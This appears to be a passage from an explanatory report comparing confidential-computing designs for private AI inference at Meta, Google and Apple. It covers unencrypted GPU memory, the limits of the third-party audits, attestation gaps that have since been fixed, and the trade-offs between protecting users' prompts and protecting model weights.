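| NVIDIA: "not even the system's builders" can look at users' data | NVIDIA lists encrypted communication paths and attestation, but not encrypted GPU memory. |

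Meta's paper is the most candid of these documents, but it contradicts itself about HBM. The correct statement appears in a short list of "other considerations", while the table of threats lists the broader claim as a defence against physical attacks. Someone who reads only the table would think that an attacker with a probe could get only ciphertext.

Elsewhere, Meta writes that AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware relies on access restrictions and on encryption "when data leaves the hardware package". This describes the H100's memory well, because the HBM is inside the package, but it is wrong for NVLink on Hopper, where data leaves the package in plaintext.

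Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) makes a narrower promise, that only the user's device and the selected TEEs can decrypt a request. This can be true even if the GPU's memory holds plaintext, since the GPU is part of the TEE. Google's *Private AI Compute*, the public announcement of its service, calls the system a "secure, fortified space", which doesn't rule out plaintext in GPU memory either.

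Web search is an exception to Meta's promise. When the model searches for current information, it writes a query based on the user's prompt and sends it in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each prompt to five queries of 100 characters each, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave the protected system. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, but they can contain a name or a medical condition, and no form of memory encryption would protect them. Users can see the queries afterwards or turn web search off.

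### What the auditors tested

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine its system, and Google hired NCC Group to examine its own. Apple provides a SOC 3 report, a type of public audit report on a company's internal controls, which includes *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out the audit.

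| Audit | Scope and effort | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, for Meta | Design, infrastructure and code; 12 engineer-weeks | 28 findings, of which Meta fixed 16 fully and 4 partly | No physical tests; AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers excluded |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues, for Meta | Design, code and GPU configuration; 115 person-days | 21 findings, 16 of them fixed | AMD's and NVIDIA's own services excluded |
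| Anderson and colleagues, for Google | Architecture and selected components; 100 person-days | Main findings rated low for risk or exploitability | AMD's confidential computing platform excluded |
| Apple's SOC 3 report | Controls over the system for provisioning Private Cloud Compute | Covers May 2025 to April 2026 | Period ended before Apple announced the use of NVIDIA GPUs |

None of these audits measured whether an AI chip encrypts its memory. Meta's H100s don't, but a customer of the other two services might wrongly assume that an audit had checked. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that the details of NVIDIA's attestation aren't publicly documented, and that Meta's guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies with "imperfect track records".

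The audits were still valuable because they found ways to defeat the system while attestation succeeded. In one case, the CVM loaded a settings file after the hardware had hashed the CVM's software. A Meta insider could have added a setting that made the CVM load extra code, which could have copied every message. The attestation report would still have contained the correct hash, because the hash did not cover the settings file.

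The hash also left out the tables that the hypervisor supplied to describe the server's hardware. A false table could have defined an imaginary device with permission to read the CVM's memory. Meta now restricts the settings the file can contain and checks the tables during start-up.

The two reviews of Meta's system differ on physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered them improbable as long as Meta ensured that only its own machines were used, partly because such attacks would require custom tools and unusual skill. Their report came out in August 2025, two months before TEE.fail described a cheap interposer.

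Hess and colleagues were more cautious and counted Meta engineers with lasting physical access as a threat. They recommended locked enclosures, numbered tamper-evident seals, and switches that cut the power when someone opens a server. Meta now publishes a record of each approved processor's certificate, but Hess and colleagues rated the problem only partly resolved because outsiders can't tell from this record whether anyone has tampered with a processor.

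Meta's random routing gives some protection against a tapped server. Suppose an attacker has tapped one server in 1,000 and Meta spreads requests evenly. Each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching a tapped server, and the attacker can't steer a particular person's messages there. But someone who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of having at least one exposed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker may also recognise the senders, because Bakos Lang and colleagues found that each batch of messages included their display names.

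### Protecting prompts and protecting weights

Meta and Google designed these services mainly to protect users' prompts from the company that runs the model. The same hardware may not work equally well for a developer who wants to protect model weights from the company that owns the servers.

At the time of the review by Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta wrote its summaries with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Anyone can download that model's weights, so an attacker would have gained nothing by reading them from an H100's HBM. The only secrets worth stealing were the users' messages, which were in the same memory, and a private model that Meta ran on separate machines to check the summaries.

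Apple has both interests on Google Cloud. Its users want to keep their prompts from Apple and Google, and Apple may want to keep its weights from Google, although Google is an unusual host because it helped build the models. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who both work at Google, say that the joint platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. Apple's announcement explains at length how the system protects user data but doesn't discuss protecting weights.

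A developer can usually demand better evidence than a phone user. Developers can read the GPU's report themselves, withhold the decryption key until the machine passes verification, and require the contract to specify the exact GPU model and a right to inspect it. A phone user has to accept whatever policy the company built into the app.

But the developer has more to lose from a single failure, because one tapped server can expose the whole model. Neither random routing nor deleting data after each request protects the weights, which have to stay in memory for the next request. Unencrypted HBM is therefore a more serious gap for a developer with valuable weights than for most users of a service like Meta's.

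Users benefit from a public log that lets outsiders examine everything that handles their prompts, but developers want to keep the model secret. Meta compromises by logging a hash of each model and withholding the weights from the public. Hess and colleagues report that Meta shares such private files only with outside firms that have signed confidentiality agreements. The hash makes it harder for Meta to swap models without leaving a record, but researchers can't use it to study how the model behaves.

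This arrangement is safe only if a secret model file can't contain a hidden program. Hess and colleagues found that Meta stored its models in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened. A malicious model file could therefore have run unpublished code inside the CVM. Meta has since switched to a format that holds only the weights. Outsiders also can't read Meta's system prompts, the standing instructions to the model, which influence what it includes in plaintext web searches.
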